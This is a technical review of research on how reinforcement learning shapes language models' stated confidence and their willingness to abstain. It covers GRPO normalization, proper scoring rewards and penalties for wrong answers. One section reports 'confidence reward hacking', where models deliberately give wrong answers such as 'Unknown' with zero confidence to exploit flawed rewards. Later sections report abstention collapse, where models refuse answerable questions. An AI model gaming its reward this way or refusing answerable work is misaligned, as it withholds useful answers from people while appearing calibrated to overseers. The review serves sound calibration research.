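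In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems using GRPO, with a reward for correctness. They measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the words it wrote. On problems from AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training.

They also report that overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on average across five mathematics benchmarks when they measured confidence from the model's word probabilities. Their overconfidence measure is like expected calibration error but counts only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy. When they instead asked the model to state its confidence, overconfidence fell from 0.426 to 0.363. Expected calibration error fell with both methods, from 0.311 to 0.248 for word probabilities and from 0.435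 to 0.372 for stated confidence, while accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points. The reported rise in overconfidence is also hard to interpret, because under the paper's formula overconfidence cannot exceed expected calibration error, yet 0.362 is well above 0.248.

A reward for correctness allows a model to put all its probability on a single correct response but doesn't require it, because a model that spreads its probability over several correct responses earns just as much. This contradicts Ma and colleagues, who argue that such a reward makes overconfidence inevitable because the best policy concentrates its probability on one response. A model can also be certain to write "17" without having estimated the chance that 17 is right.

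None of this yet involves lopsided error costs, because a model rewarded only for correctness gets the same reward whether it states 10% or 100% confidence. The reward does favor guessing over saying "I don't know", but that affects only the choice of answer. Error management theory therefore makes no prediction about stated confidence here, and the rise in confidence must be a side effect of learning to answer.

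### How GRPO can exaggerate forecasts

The training algorithm can also cause overconfidence, even when the reward is a strictly proper scoring rule. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to forecast events that depend partly on chance, using negative log loss as the reward.

The first experiment used simulated yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own frequency of "yes". A tiny model learned to pick a probability between 1% and 99% for each category. After training with GRPO, it stated 99% wherever the true probability was above one half and 1% wherever it was below. Two other common algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), produced forecasts close to the true probabilities. Calibration error was 0.239 with GRPO and at most 0.005 with the other two.

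The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a particular gene's activity in a laboratory experiment would strongly affect a pattern of activity in other genes. Calibration error on new genes was 0.292 with GRPO, 0.038 with PPO and 0.040 with RLOO. Accuracy was 67% or 68% with all three methods, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed GRPO's poor calibration.

The algorithms measure how good a reward was in different ways. PPO subtracts a learned prediction of the reward, and RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the whole group of responses, then usually divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary.

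To see what the division does, suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and in a group of four forecasts, two are 0.68 and two are 0.72.

| Outcome | Chance | Score of 0.72 relative to the group average | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.7 | +0.0286 | +1 |
| Event does not happen | 0.3 | −0.0668 | −1 |
| Average | | 0.00 | +0.4 |

Before the division, the higher forecast gains a little when the event happens and loses more than twice as much when it does not. These effects balance on average, as they should when the forecasts lie evenly around the truth. The division makes the gain and the loss equal in size. Since the event usually happens, training then favours the higher forecast, 0.72. The same happens at the next step with forecasts of 0.72 and 0.76, and so on up to 0.99.

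Algebra gives the general result. Let the forecasts in a group be close together, with average c and standard deviation s, and let p be the true probability. A forecast of c′ then receives an average push of roughly

(c′ − c)(p − c) / [c(1 − c)] without the division, and

(c′ − c)(2p − 1) / s with it.

Without the division, the push on the forecast c changes direction when c passes the true probability p, so training settles at p. With the division, the direction depends only on whether p is above or below one half, so the forecast keeps moving until it reaches a limit.

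Leaving out the division fixes this. Bereket and Leskovec prove that the average update is then exactly proportional to the correct one, and in their experiments calibration error fell to 0.002 on the simulated questions and 0.036 on the gene data. GRPO had made high probabilities too high and low ones too low, so the original error was not a bias towards the less harmful mistake.

The derivation assumes that every forecast in a group is scored against the same outcome. When a model rates its own answers, some answers in a group may be right and others wrong, so the effect could differ. Still, anyone studying how error costs affect confidence should leave out the division.

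### Punishing overconfidence and underconfidence unequally

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) did leave it out in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. Their study is the closest direct test of whether lopsided costs bias a model's stated probabilities. The reward is f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one, where c is the model's stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is p × f(c) + (1 − p) × g(c).

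One of their schemes, the Brier-log hybrid, pays c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The expected reward simplifies to

c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c).

The slope of the expected reward is 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − c), which is zero when the stated confidence c equals the true probability p, so the honest statement earns the most. When p is 0.7, stating 0.7 earns 0.339 on average, stating 0.9 earns 0.209 and stating 0.5 earns 0.292. Overstating by 0.2 therefore lowers the average reward by 0.130, while understating by 0.2 lowers it by only 0.047.

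The other schemes in the main comparison vary this imbalance. Brier-1, which Damani and colleagues introduced, pays 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. It punishes errors in both directions equally. The schemes that Tan and colleagues call Overconfidence-k punish overconfidence less than underconfidence, those called Underconfidence-k do the reverse, and a larger k makes the imbalance stronger. Their formulas give these losses in expected reward when the true probability is 0.7:

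| Scheme | Loss from stating 0.9 | Loss from stating 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Overconfidence-1 | 0.028 | 0.033 |
| Brier-1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-1 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

All these schemes can favour honesty because the slope of the expected reward has the form (p − c) × H(c), where H(c) is never negative. If H is positive, the expected reward rises until c reaches p and then falls. The designer can choose H to set how heavily the scheme punishes errors at each level of confidence. H is constant for Brier-1, grows with confidence for the Underconfidence schemes and the hybrid, and shrinks with confidence for the Overconfidence schemes. It is zero for the scheme that rewards only correctness.

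These schemes are also linked to the decision threshold. Suppose a quiz pays 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −t / (1 − t) for a wrong answer, so that answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above t. Stating a confidence of c is like agreeing to answer in every quiz whose threshold is below c and declining in the rest. The hybrid adds up the results over all thresholds from 0 to 1 with equal weight, while Brier-1 gives more weight to low thresholds. Tan and colleagues prove that every scheme of this kind can be written as such a sum, apart from constants. Using the full range of penalties makes the exact confidence stated matter, which a single cost ratio does not do.

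#### The biases they measured

The researchers trained three small models to give an answer and a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100. They trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) on four datasets: the mathematics sets BigMath and DeepMath, HotpotQA, and a modified HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing. They trained Qwen 3 (4B) on DeepMath and the modified HotpotQA, and Gemma 4 (E2B) on the modified HotpotQA only. The table gives each trained model's average confidence minus its accuracy, in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

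| Scheme | BigMath, Qwen 2.5 | DeepMath, Qwen 2.5 | HotpotQA, Qwen 2.5 | Modified HotpotQA, Qwen 2.5 | Modified HotpotQA, Qwen 3 | Modified HotpotQA, Gemma 4 | DeepMath, Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32 | 57 | 33 | 55 | 38 | 59 | 45 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 18 | 8 | 33 | 23 | 33 | 39 | 10 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 4 | 1 | 13 | 1 | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Overconfidence-1 | 2 | −3 | 16 | 12 | 14 | 9 | 27 |
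| Brier-1 | 2 | −1 | 12 | 6 | 15 | −6 | 6 |
| Underconfidence-1 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 8 | 14 | 9 | 35 |
| Underconfidence-4 | −4 | −4 | 11 | 6 | 16 | 2 | 7 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 1 | −3 | 11 | 5 | 18 | 2 | 6 |

Overconfidence tends to shrink from the top of the table to the bottom, as Tan and colleagues predicted. They treat Qwen 3 on DeepMath as an exception, because that model often broke the required answer format.

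However, most of the fall comes in the first few rows, where the schemes differ in strength as well as balance. A reward for correctness alone is not lopsided with respect to confidence, yet it leaves the most overconfidence. Overconfidence-1000 is only slightly lopsided at a true probability of 0.7, and it barely penalizes misstated confidence in either direction. On BigMath, Qwen 2.5 began this training with an average confidence of about 95% and an accuracy of 25%. A weak incentive may have left much of that overconfidence in place.

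Differences are smaller and less consistent between schemes of more similar strength. Models trained with Overconfidence-4 were more overconfident than those trained with Underconfidence-4 in six of the seven settings, by 2 to 11 points, but Qwen 2.5 showed the reverse on the modified HotpotQA. Overconfidence-1 and Underconfidence-1, which are only mildly lopsided, produced the predicted order in just two settings. Replacing Brier-1 with the hybrid made Qwen 2.5 less confident relative to its accuracy, by one to two points on all four datasets, but made Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 more confident relative to theirs on the modified HotpotQA. Tan and colleagues report a single value for each setting, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

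The schemes are named for the direction in which they push a model's confidence, not for whether the model ends up overconfident or underconfident. The two Underconfidence schemes and the hybrid together produced 21 results, and in 18 of them the model was still overconfident on average.

Average overconfidence can also be near zero when large errors in opposite directions cancel out. After training with Brier-1 on BigMath, Qwen 2.5 was overconfident by only 2 points overall, but it was underconfident by 9 points on easy problems and overconfident by 19 on hard ones. With the hybrid, the figures were 10 and 17. The model lowered its confidence on harder problems, but not by enough to match its lower accuracy.

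#### Why an honest optimum can still produce a bias

A perfect learner would state the true probability under any of the schemes that score confidence, however lopsided the penalties. The penalties for misstatements matter only if something stops the model from learning to do this. McKay and Efferson argued similarly that false beliefs can evolve only under a constraint.

One possible constraint is imprecision. During training, a language model picks its words partly at random, so the number it writes varies from one response to the next. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the written number is always 0.2 above or below the model's usual level, with equal chance. Under Brier-1 the best level is still 0.7. Under the hybrid, the best level m satisfies

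1 = 0.3 × ½ × [1 / (0.8 − m) + 1 / (1.2 − m)],

which gives m = 0.6. The model should then write 0.4 half the time and 0.8 the other half, so it will understate its chances by 10 points on average. The lower level is a safety margin against the heavier penalty for overconfidence. If the variation is only 0.1 either way, the margin shrinks to 3 points.

Doubt about the true probability does not have this effect, because the expected reward is linear in p and so only the average probability matters. A model that thinks its chance of being right is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9 should state 0.7 under every one of these schemes. So should a model that cannot tell apart two equally common kinds of question, one of which it answers correctly 50% of the time and the other 90%. This contradicts Tan and colleagues' suggestion that a model unsure of its chance of being right has an incentive to lean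 towards the less heavily punished error.

Another possible cause is that training ended before the models finished learning. They started out overconfident, and the schemes corrected them at very different speeds. For a model that states 0.95 when it should state 0.7, lowering its confidence slightly raises the expected reward ten times as fast under the hybrid as under Brier-1, and about 11 times as fast under Brier-1 as under Overconfidence-1000. Training lasted a fixed number of steps, from 60 for Gemma 4 to 500 for Qwen 2.5. Even if every model would eventually have become calibrated, those with weaker incentives could have been further from calibration when training ended.

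To help separate the effect of the penalties' strength from that of their balance, researchers could multiply the squared penalty in Brier-1 by one-tenth. This would penalize misstatements almost as lightly as Overconfidence-1000 does, but equally in both directions. If the model stayed just as overconfident, weak incentives would explain the result without any lopsidedness. Longer training would also help, since a bias caused by unfinished learning should fade, while a safety margin should remain as long as the written numbers vary.

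The results are moderate evidence of a small belief distortion. They concern only what the models wrote, so they don't show whether the models' internal representations changed too.

### When a reward for honesty pays for wrong answers

A model can make its stated confidence accurate by learning how often it is right, or by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Some reward functions give a higher reward for the second strategy, which Tan and colleagues call confidence reward hacking.

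The clearest case is a reward based on a proper scoring rule alone. Under the negative Brier score, a forecast that is certain and correct gets the highest possible reward, 0. A model that honestly states 70% confidence in its answer loses 0.21 on average, while a model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states zero confidence in it loses nothing. Models trained with this reward or with log loss alone had accuracies of 1% or less.

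Adding a point for a right answer helps only if the point is large enough compared with the penalty for poor calibration. Brier-2 adds a point but doubles the squared penalty. A model that does its best and honestly reports its chance p then earns

2p² − p

on average. This is negative whenever p is below one half. At a 30% chance, for example, an honest attempt earns −0.12, so a deliberately wrong answer is better. Under Brier-1 an honest attempt earns p², or 0.09 at the same chance, and trying is always worthwhile. A similar scheme, Log-1, adds one point to the log score, and it makes honest attempts a losing choice below a chance of about 65%.

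Qwen 2.5 learned to exploit these schemes on the modified HotpotQA. Its accuracy there depended on the reward and on how many of the necessary paragraphs it had:

| Reward | Both paragraphs present | One missing | Both missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Brier-1 | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Brier-2 | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Log-1 | 20% | 6% | 2% |

The proportional loss was largest on the hardest questions, where honest attempts received the lowest reward. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

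With a reward for correctness, Qwen 2.5 had an accuracy of 42% on DeepMath. Both schemes reduced this to almost zero. On ordinary HotpotQA, they reduced its accuracy by a point or less from about 66%. Qwen 3 reached 79% on DeepMath with Log-1, its best result there under any scheme. A faulty reward may therefore do no visible harm if a model can answer most of the questions.

The problem does not show up in calibration scores. On the modified HotpotQA, Qwen 2.5 had a lower calibration error with Log-1 (0.024) than with Brier-1 (0.064), even though its overall accuracy was 10% with Log-1 and 42% with Brier-1. The model's low confidence with Log-1 was appropriate for the answers it gave. The reward had biased its choice of answers, so this is a decision bias and not a belief distortion.

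A proper scoring scheme avoids the loophole if, at the lowest possible confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. Brier-1 meets this condition because both earn 0 at zero confidence, but Brier-2 does not, because a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one 0. Damani and colleagues had already proved that adding a point for correctness works with the Brier score but not with log loss, whose penalties have no limit. Tan and colleagues made the log reward work by multiplying the log term by about 0.19 and setting the minimum confidence to about 0.5%. Accuracy then stayed close to that of models rewarded only for correctness.

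A scheme can pass this test and still give a model little incentive to improve. Qwen 2.5 scored only 26% on DeepMath with the Brier-log hybrid, compared with 42% under a reward for correctness, possibly because the hybrid gives little reward for becoming more accurate when confidence is low. At a 20% chance of success, each extra percentage point of accuracy raises the expected reward by about 0.002 under the hybrid, 0.004 under Brier-1 and 0.01 under the reward for correctness.

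### How well proper scoring repairs calibration

Damani and colleagues call training with the Brier-1 reward "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards" (RLCR). On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error was 0.03 after RLCR and 0.37 after training for correctness alone, while accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%). For models trained on mathematics, the calibration error was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 without it.

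Tan and colleagues found similar improvements with smaller models. On BigMath, Qwen 2.5 had a calibration error of 0.32 when trained with a reward for correctness and 0.02 when trained with Brier-1. The error fell less on ordinary HotpotQA, from 0.33 to 0.12.

Researchers disagree about whether improving calibration reduces accuracy. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and measured 32.8% accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with 40.0% after ordinary GRPO when both models had to state a confidence. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems. Across five mathematics benchmarks the average loss was under one point, but on LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems, accuracy fell from 32.0% to 26.7%.

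Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to a conflict between training for accuracy and training for calibration. If a model tends to be more confident when it is right, an update that makes right answers more likely will also raise its average confidence, but calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering it. Their method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), trains the reasoning and answer only on correctness, and the words that state the confidence only on calibration. It reached an average accuracy of 60.8% and a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR.

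However, DCPO's calibration reward is not a proper scoring rule. It penalises the absolute distance between the stated confidence and a target that mixes the individual answer's result with the whole group's success rate. If the two have equal weight and 70% of the group's answers are right, the target is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. A model that cannot tell which of its answers are right then minimises its average penalty by stating 0.85, which is 15 percentage points above its actual accuracy. Giving more weight to the group's success rate reduces this incentive but makes it harder for the model to learn which answers deserve more confidence.

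Unfamiliar tasks are a harder test, because a model could learn the typical success rate of its training questions and state that number every time. On the six sets of questions that Damani and colleagues did not use for training, calibration error was 0.21 after RLCR, compared with 0.46 after training for correctness and 0.40 before any reinforcement learning. The RLCR model's stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as it did on HotpotQA (AUROC 0.68 versus 0.69). A second language model, trained separately to judge the answers of the model rewarded for correctness, had a calibration error of 0.24 and an AUROC of 0.58 on these sets.

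The researchers suggest that RLCR may carry over better because the model reasons about its uncertainty in writing, because its confidence has to keep adapting as its accuracy improves during training, or because one model can use what it learned from solving the problems. Even so, an error of 0.21 means that the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points on new kinds of question.

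## Training language models with penalties for wrong answers

Developers can also penalise a model's mistakes without asking it to state its confidence. The usual scheme gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a negative score for a wrong answer. This is the closest language model training comes to the lopsided costs in error management theory. Because the reward depends on what the model does, the model can respond by changing how confident it must be before it answers, without forming a false belief.

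### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests reward guessing. After pretraining, models make errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Later training could teach them to answer "I don't know", but a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else doesn't reward this. A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, while abstaining scores 0. In an example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a model that guesses a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so over thousands of questions it will outscore a model that answers "I don't know".

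Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A model trained to do well on such tests can give confident-sounding wrong answers while accurately estimating its chance of being right, so the guessing is a decision bias that need not involve overconfidence. A small penalty for wrong answers would change the best policy. If a model has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing someone's birthday, abstaining is better once a wrong answer loses more than 1/364 of a point.

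### The abstention threshold

Let λ be the number of points that a wrong answer loses, and p the chance that the model's answer is right. Answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average and abstaining earns 0, so the decision threshold is

λ / (1 + λ).

Here a wrong answer is the false positive and a needless abstention is the false negative. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a threshold t in each question and setting the penalty at t / (1 − t), which is the same rule in reverse. (They give the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

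Stating the penalty in the prompt often has little effect on a model that was not trained with it. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a wrong answer would lose up to 100 points. No model abstained on any of 1,273 medical questions, although their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. The penalty had more effect on graduate-level science questions, and GPT-4o abstained on 21% of them when the penalty was highest.

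### Experiments that vary the penalty

An accurate model should abstain more often as the penalty rises, so more abstention is not in itself a sign of distorted beliefs. Abstention is excessive only if the model declines to answer questions on which its chance of being right is above the threshold.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, kept the penalty at 1 and varied the reward for abstaining, r. Answering is then worthwhile when p is above (1 + r) / 2. They used GRPO to train two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as an extra option. The table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training.

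| Reward for abstaining | Threshold for answering | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Jha and colleagues report that Qwen's wrong answers fell from 32.5% before training to 10.3% at the highest reward, but the 32.5% comes from a test without the "I don't know" option. With that option, the untrained model gave 27.3% wrong answers. The trained model gave 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than this, and also 17 fewer right ones. Declining to answer those questions was still reasonable under this reward, since a model that should answer only when it has at least a 65% chance of being right should not answer questions it gets right half of the time.

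Granite's jump to total abstention may not be an overshoot, because answering would have improved its score very little. The version trained with a reward of 0 for abstaining answered about a fifth of the questions and got 71% of those right. With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, that version would have earned about 0.32 points a question, compared with 0.30 for never answering. The test had only about 100 questions, too few to detect such a difference.

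Granite's abstention is much harder to defend on open-ended mathematics problems. With an abstention reward of −0.25, one version never abstained and got 66% of the problems right. The researchers had first taught another version to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong, then trained it with the same reward. It abstained on 81% of problems and got only 9% right. Under that reward, the first version gained 0.32 points per problem and the second lost 0.22. The first kept answering because the original model almost never abstained, so reinforcement learning had no abstentions to reward. The second started out abstaining too often to recover. Their different starting points mattered more than the reward.

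Other models settled at moderate rates of abstention. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions with retrieved documents, using a penalty of 1 for wrong answers and no reward for abstaining. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. When abstaining was penalized as much as a wrong answer, the trained model almost never abstained and gave 39.5% wrong answers. The abstention rate rose gradually, from 15% to 24% to 34%, as the reward for abstaining increased from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5.

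Mohamadi and colleagues used much larger penalties. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B for each penalty from 0 to 20, on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on 19.5% and got 77.5% right. With a penalty of 10, its abstention rate on easy puzzles rose to 97% early in training and then fell to about 10%, but it kept abstaining on nearly all the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

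With a penalty of 20, a model should answer only if it has at least a 95% chance of being right, so some increase in abstention was appropriate. But the model trained with a penalty of 10 was right on more than 99% of the puzzles it answered. Scored with a penalty of 20, it would have earned 0.56 points a puzzle, while abstaining on every puzzle earned nothing. The same network could therefore have learned a much better policy, so this collapse was a failure of training.

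Their results on competition mathematics problems, with the larger Qwen3.5-4B, show how a model can abstain a great deal without such a failure:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold for answering | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removed about 19 right answers per 100 problems and only 2.5 wrong ones. This implies that the model's accuracy on the problems it gave up was about 88%, just under the 91% needed to justify answering at the higher penalty. A user might reasonably find the model too cautious, but in that case the designer set the penalty too high.

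### How abstention can take over

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation for the collapses at high penalties. It shows how training can lead a model to stop answering questions that it would almost certainly get right.

Suppose half of the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. The penalty for a wrong answer is 4.5 points, so the threshold for answering is 82%. Answering an easy question earns 0.45 points on average and answering a hard one loses 3.4, so the best policy is to answer the easy questions and abstain on the hard ones.

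At first the model answers nearly every question and loses about 1.5 points per question, so training lowers its probability of answering. If the model had separate parameters for each question, this would happen only on the hard ones, and Che and colleagues prove that such a model would end up close to the best policy. But a language model uses the same parameters for all questions. If it does not yet distinguish easy questions from hard ones well, the heavy losses on hard questions also make it less likely to answer easy ones.

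As the model answers less, it also learns less from reward. Let a be its probability of answering and v an internal score that determines it, with a = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)). If an answer is worth m points on average, the expected reward is a × m, and its slope with respect to v is

a(1 − a) × m.

The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. A model that answers so rarely gets almost no evidence that answering easy questions would now increase its reward, as in the hot stove effect.

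Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. This might be expected to pull the model back towards answering. If v₀ is the original score and β is the weight on the penalty, the pull on v is

β × a(1 − a) × (v₀ − v).

The gradient of the KL penalty contains the same factor as the reward gradient, so the two shrink together. For a model that originally answered 88% of questions, the KL divergence at total abstention is about 2.1. With β at 0.01, the penalty subtracts 0.02 points, far less than the model would lose by answering everything.

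The decline slows over time. When a is small, v falls at a rate proportional to a, so a falls at a rate proportional to a². As a result, a shrinks roughly as 1/t, where t is training time. Meanwhile, the average reward starts negative and rises towards zero at about the same rate. A developer watching the reward would see steady improvement while the model answered less and less. The model can eventually escape this decline by learning to separate easy questions from hard ones, but this may take an extremely long time.

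Che and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of easy and hard trivia questions. The model's first word determined whether it answered or refused. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% of them right. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. All three repetitions gave the same result.

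One run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, then recovered after more than 6,000. The researchers chose mixtures on which answering every question would lose points, which is one of the conditions for collapse in their theory. They suggest that *TruthRL* avoided collapse because its data and its penalty of 1 may not have met that condition.

### When the size of the penalty disappears

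GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which exaggerated forecasts in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments, can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. If seven of eight responses abstain and the other is wrong, the wrong answer scores −2.65 after the division, whether the penalty is 1 or 100. A right answer in its place would score +2.65. When answers are this rare, every penalty therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and GRPO favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. With a penalty of 4.5, it would encourage answers at a 60% chance, although the correct threshold is 82%.

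The same arithmetic can make a model too cautious if the correct threshold is low. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent, a model that looks up information before it answers. The agent earned 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a small fixed reward for refusing. When refusing earned nothing, the agent got 49% of questions right. When refusing earned 0.05, the agent should have refused only questions it had less than a 5% chance of getting right, but it refused 99.9% of all questions.

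Zhang and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the agent earned only about a tenth of what it could have earned by answering. It may have kept refusing because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards in each group. Once most responses in a group are refusals, a refusal reward of 0.05 has the same effect as one of 0.5, and a rare answer again needs a 50% chance of being right before training favors it. The agent's starting point also mattered. At a refusal reward of 0.2, an agent trained from scratch refused 92% of questions, while one that had first learned from a stronger model's searches refused only 24%.

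In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted to train one model that could adapt to any penalty. For each training problem, they picked a random risk threshold t between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt and set the penalty for a wrong answer at t / (1 − t). After GRPO training on mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B's refusal rate hardly depended on t. The model refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty. Wu and colleagues attributed this to noise from mixing many thresholds.

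*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, by He, He and colleagues (2026), gives a more specific cause. They reproduced the failure and found that most groups contained only one or two different rewards. If half of a group abstains and half gives wrong answers, GRPO scores the abstentions +1 and the wrong answers −1 at any threshold above zero. The training signal therefore carries almost no information about how the thresholds differ, and a model that learns to abstain at high thresholds can start abstaining at low ones too.

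This may not be the whole explanation. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model with varying penalties, using a version of GRPO without the division. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 points for separately trained models. The researchers suspect the model mostly adapted to the average penalty.

### Repairs

He and colleagues removed the division, but the penalty was then 9 at a threshold of 90% and 99 at 99%, large enough for a few updates to dominate training. They therefore multiplied every reward by (1 − t)^b, where t is the threshold. This does not change the best decision, because all the rewards at a given threshold are multiplied by the same positive number. With t at 0.9 and b at 1, a right answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9, so the threshold is still 90%. They raised b gradually from 0 to 1, because the model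 again failed to distinguish the thresholds when b was 1 from the start.

The repaired method made Qwen3-4B clearly sensitive to the threshold t. As t rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's average abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the requested 90%. When forced to answer every question, it got 57.4% right, close to the 58.2% of a model rewarded only for correctness, so it had not lost the ability to answer.

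Zhang and colleagues instead gave each question its own refusal reward, based on how often an ordinary agent answered it correctly. If that success rate is p, the basic reward for refusing is 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. For a question with a 30% success rate, the reward is 0.70 when γ is 1 and 0.21 when γ is 0.2. Answering earns 0.30 on average, so it is better than refusing only in the second case. A further adjustment lowers the refusal reward when a training batch contains more refusals than expected.

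With γ at 0.2, the agent trained from scratch refused 25% of questions and got 46% right. In the version that had first learned from a stronger model, accuracy on answered questions rose from 56% to 66%, while the share of all questions answered correctly fell only from 55% to 53%. But this method no longer sets a single penalty for errors and partly prescribes how often the agent should refuse, so the refusal rate is weak evidence of how the agent itself weighs risks.

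Che and colleagues avoid the collapse by removing abstention from training. Their model must answer every question, so it keeps learning from all of them. It must also report its confidence, which they reward with a proper scoring rule, and it earns points for correct answers. Software then withholds answers whose confidence is below the threshold. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. This design follows Elkan's advice to keep costs out of the learned probabilities.

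### Did the penalties change what the models believed?

The studies that measured confidence in numbers did so mainly in models trained to report it, not in models that had learned to abstain because of penalties. Che and colleagues used a small trained classifier to read confidence from the model's internal state. These confidence estimates reached a Brier score of 0.05 in their 7-billion-parameter model. After the experiment with stated thresholds failed, Wu and colleagues trained their model to write its confidence. On factual questions unlike its training problems, its calibration error was similar to that of Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, although it answered far fewer of them correctly.

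Two teams compared penalty-trained models with models trained by RLCR, the method of Damani and colleagues, applying the abstention threshold to the RLCR models' stated confidence afterwards. In the study by Mohamadi and colleagues, penalty-trained models scored higher whenever errors carried a penalty. In the study by He and colleagues, RLCR had the better average score in a 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 versus 0.214) but the worse one in a 30-billion-parameter model (0.236 versus 0.261). Both studies compared the quality of the models' decisions, so they do not show whether penalties alter a model's estimate of its own accuracy.

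Wei and colleagues come closer, because they examined the penalised model's own output confidence. After training, confidence rose and wrong answers became less common among the most confident outputs. General pessimism should lower confidence. However, the outputs included abstentions, and a model can be confident that "I don't know" is the right response while giving its best guess a low chance of being correct. Researchers could separate these two kinds of confidence by making models trained with different penalties answer every question and state their confidence in each answer.

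Until then, the evidence favours explaining abstention by a decision rule or a training failure rather than a distorted belief. Much of the abstention at moderate penalties is what a model that judged its chances accurately should do. In the extreme cases, models often earned less reward than they would have under other policies they could learn. The collapse described by Che and colleagues can occur without any change in the model's estimate of its chances of answering correctly. Their forced-answer test shows that the model kept its knowledge, but not what confidence it would have stated.

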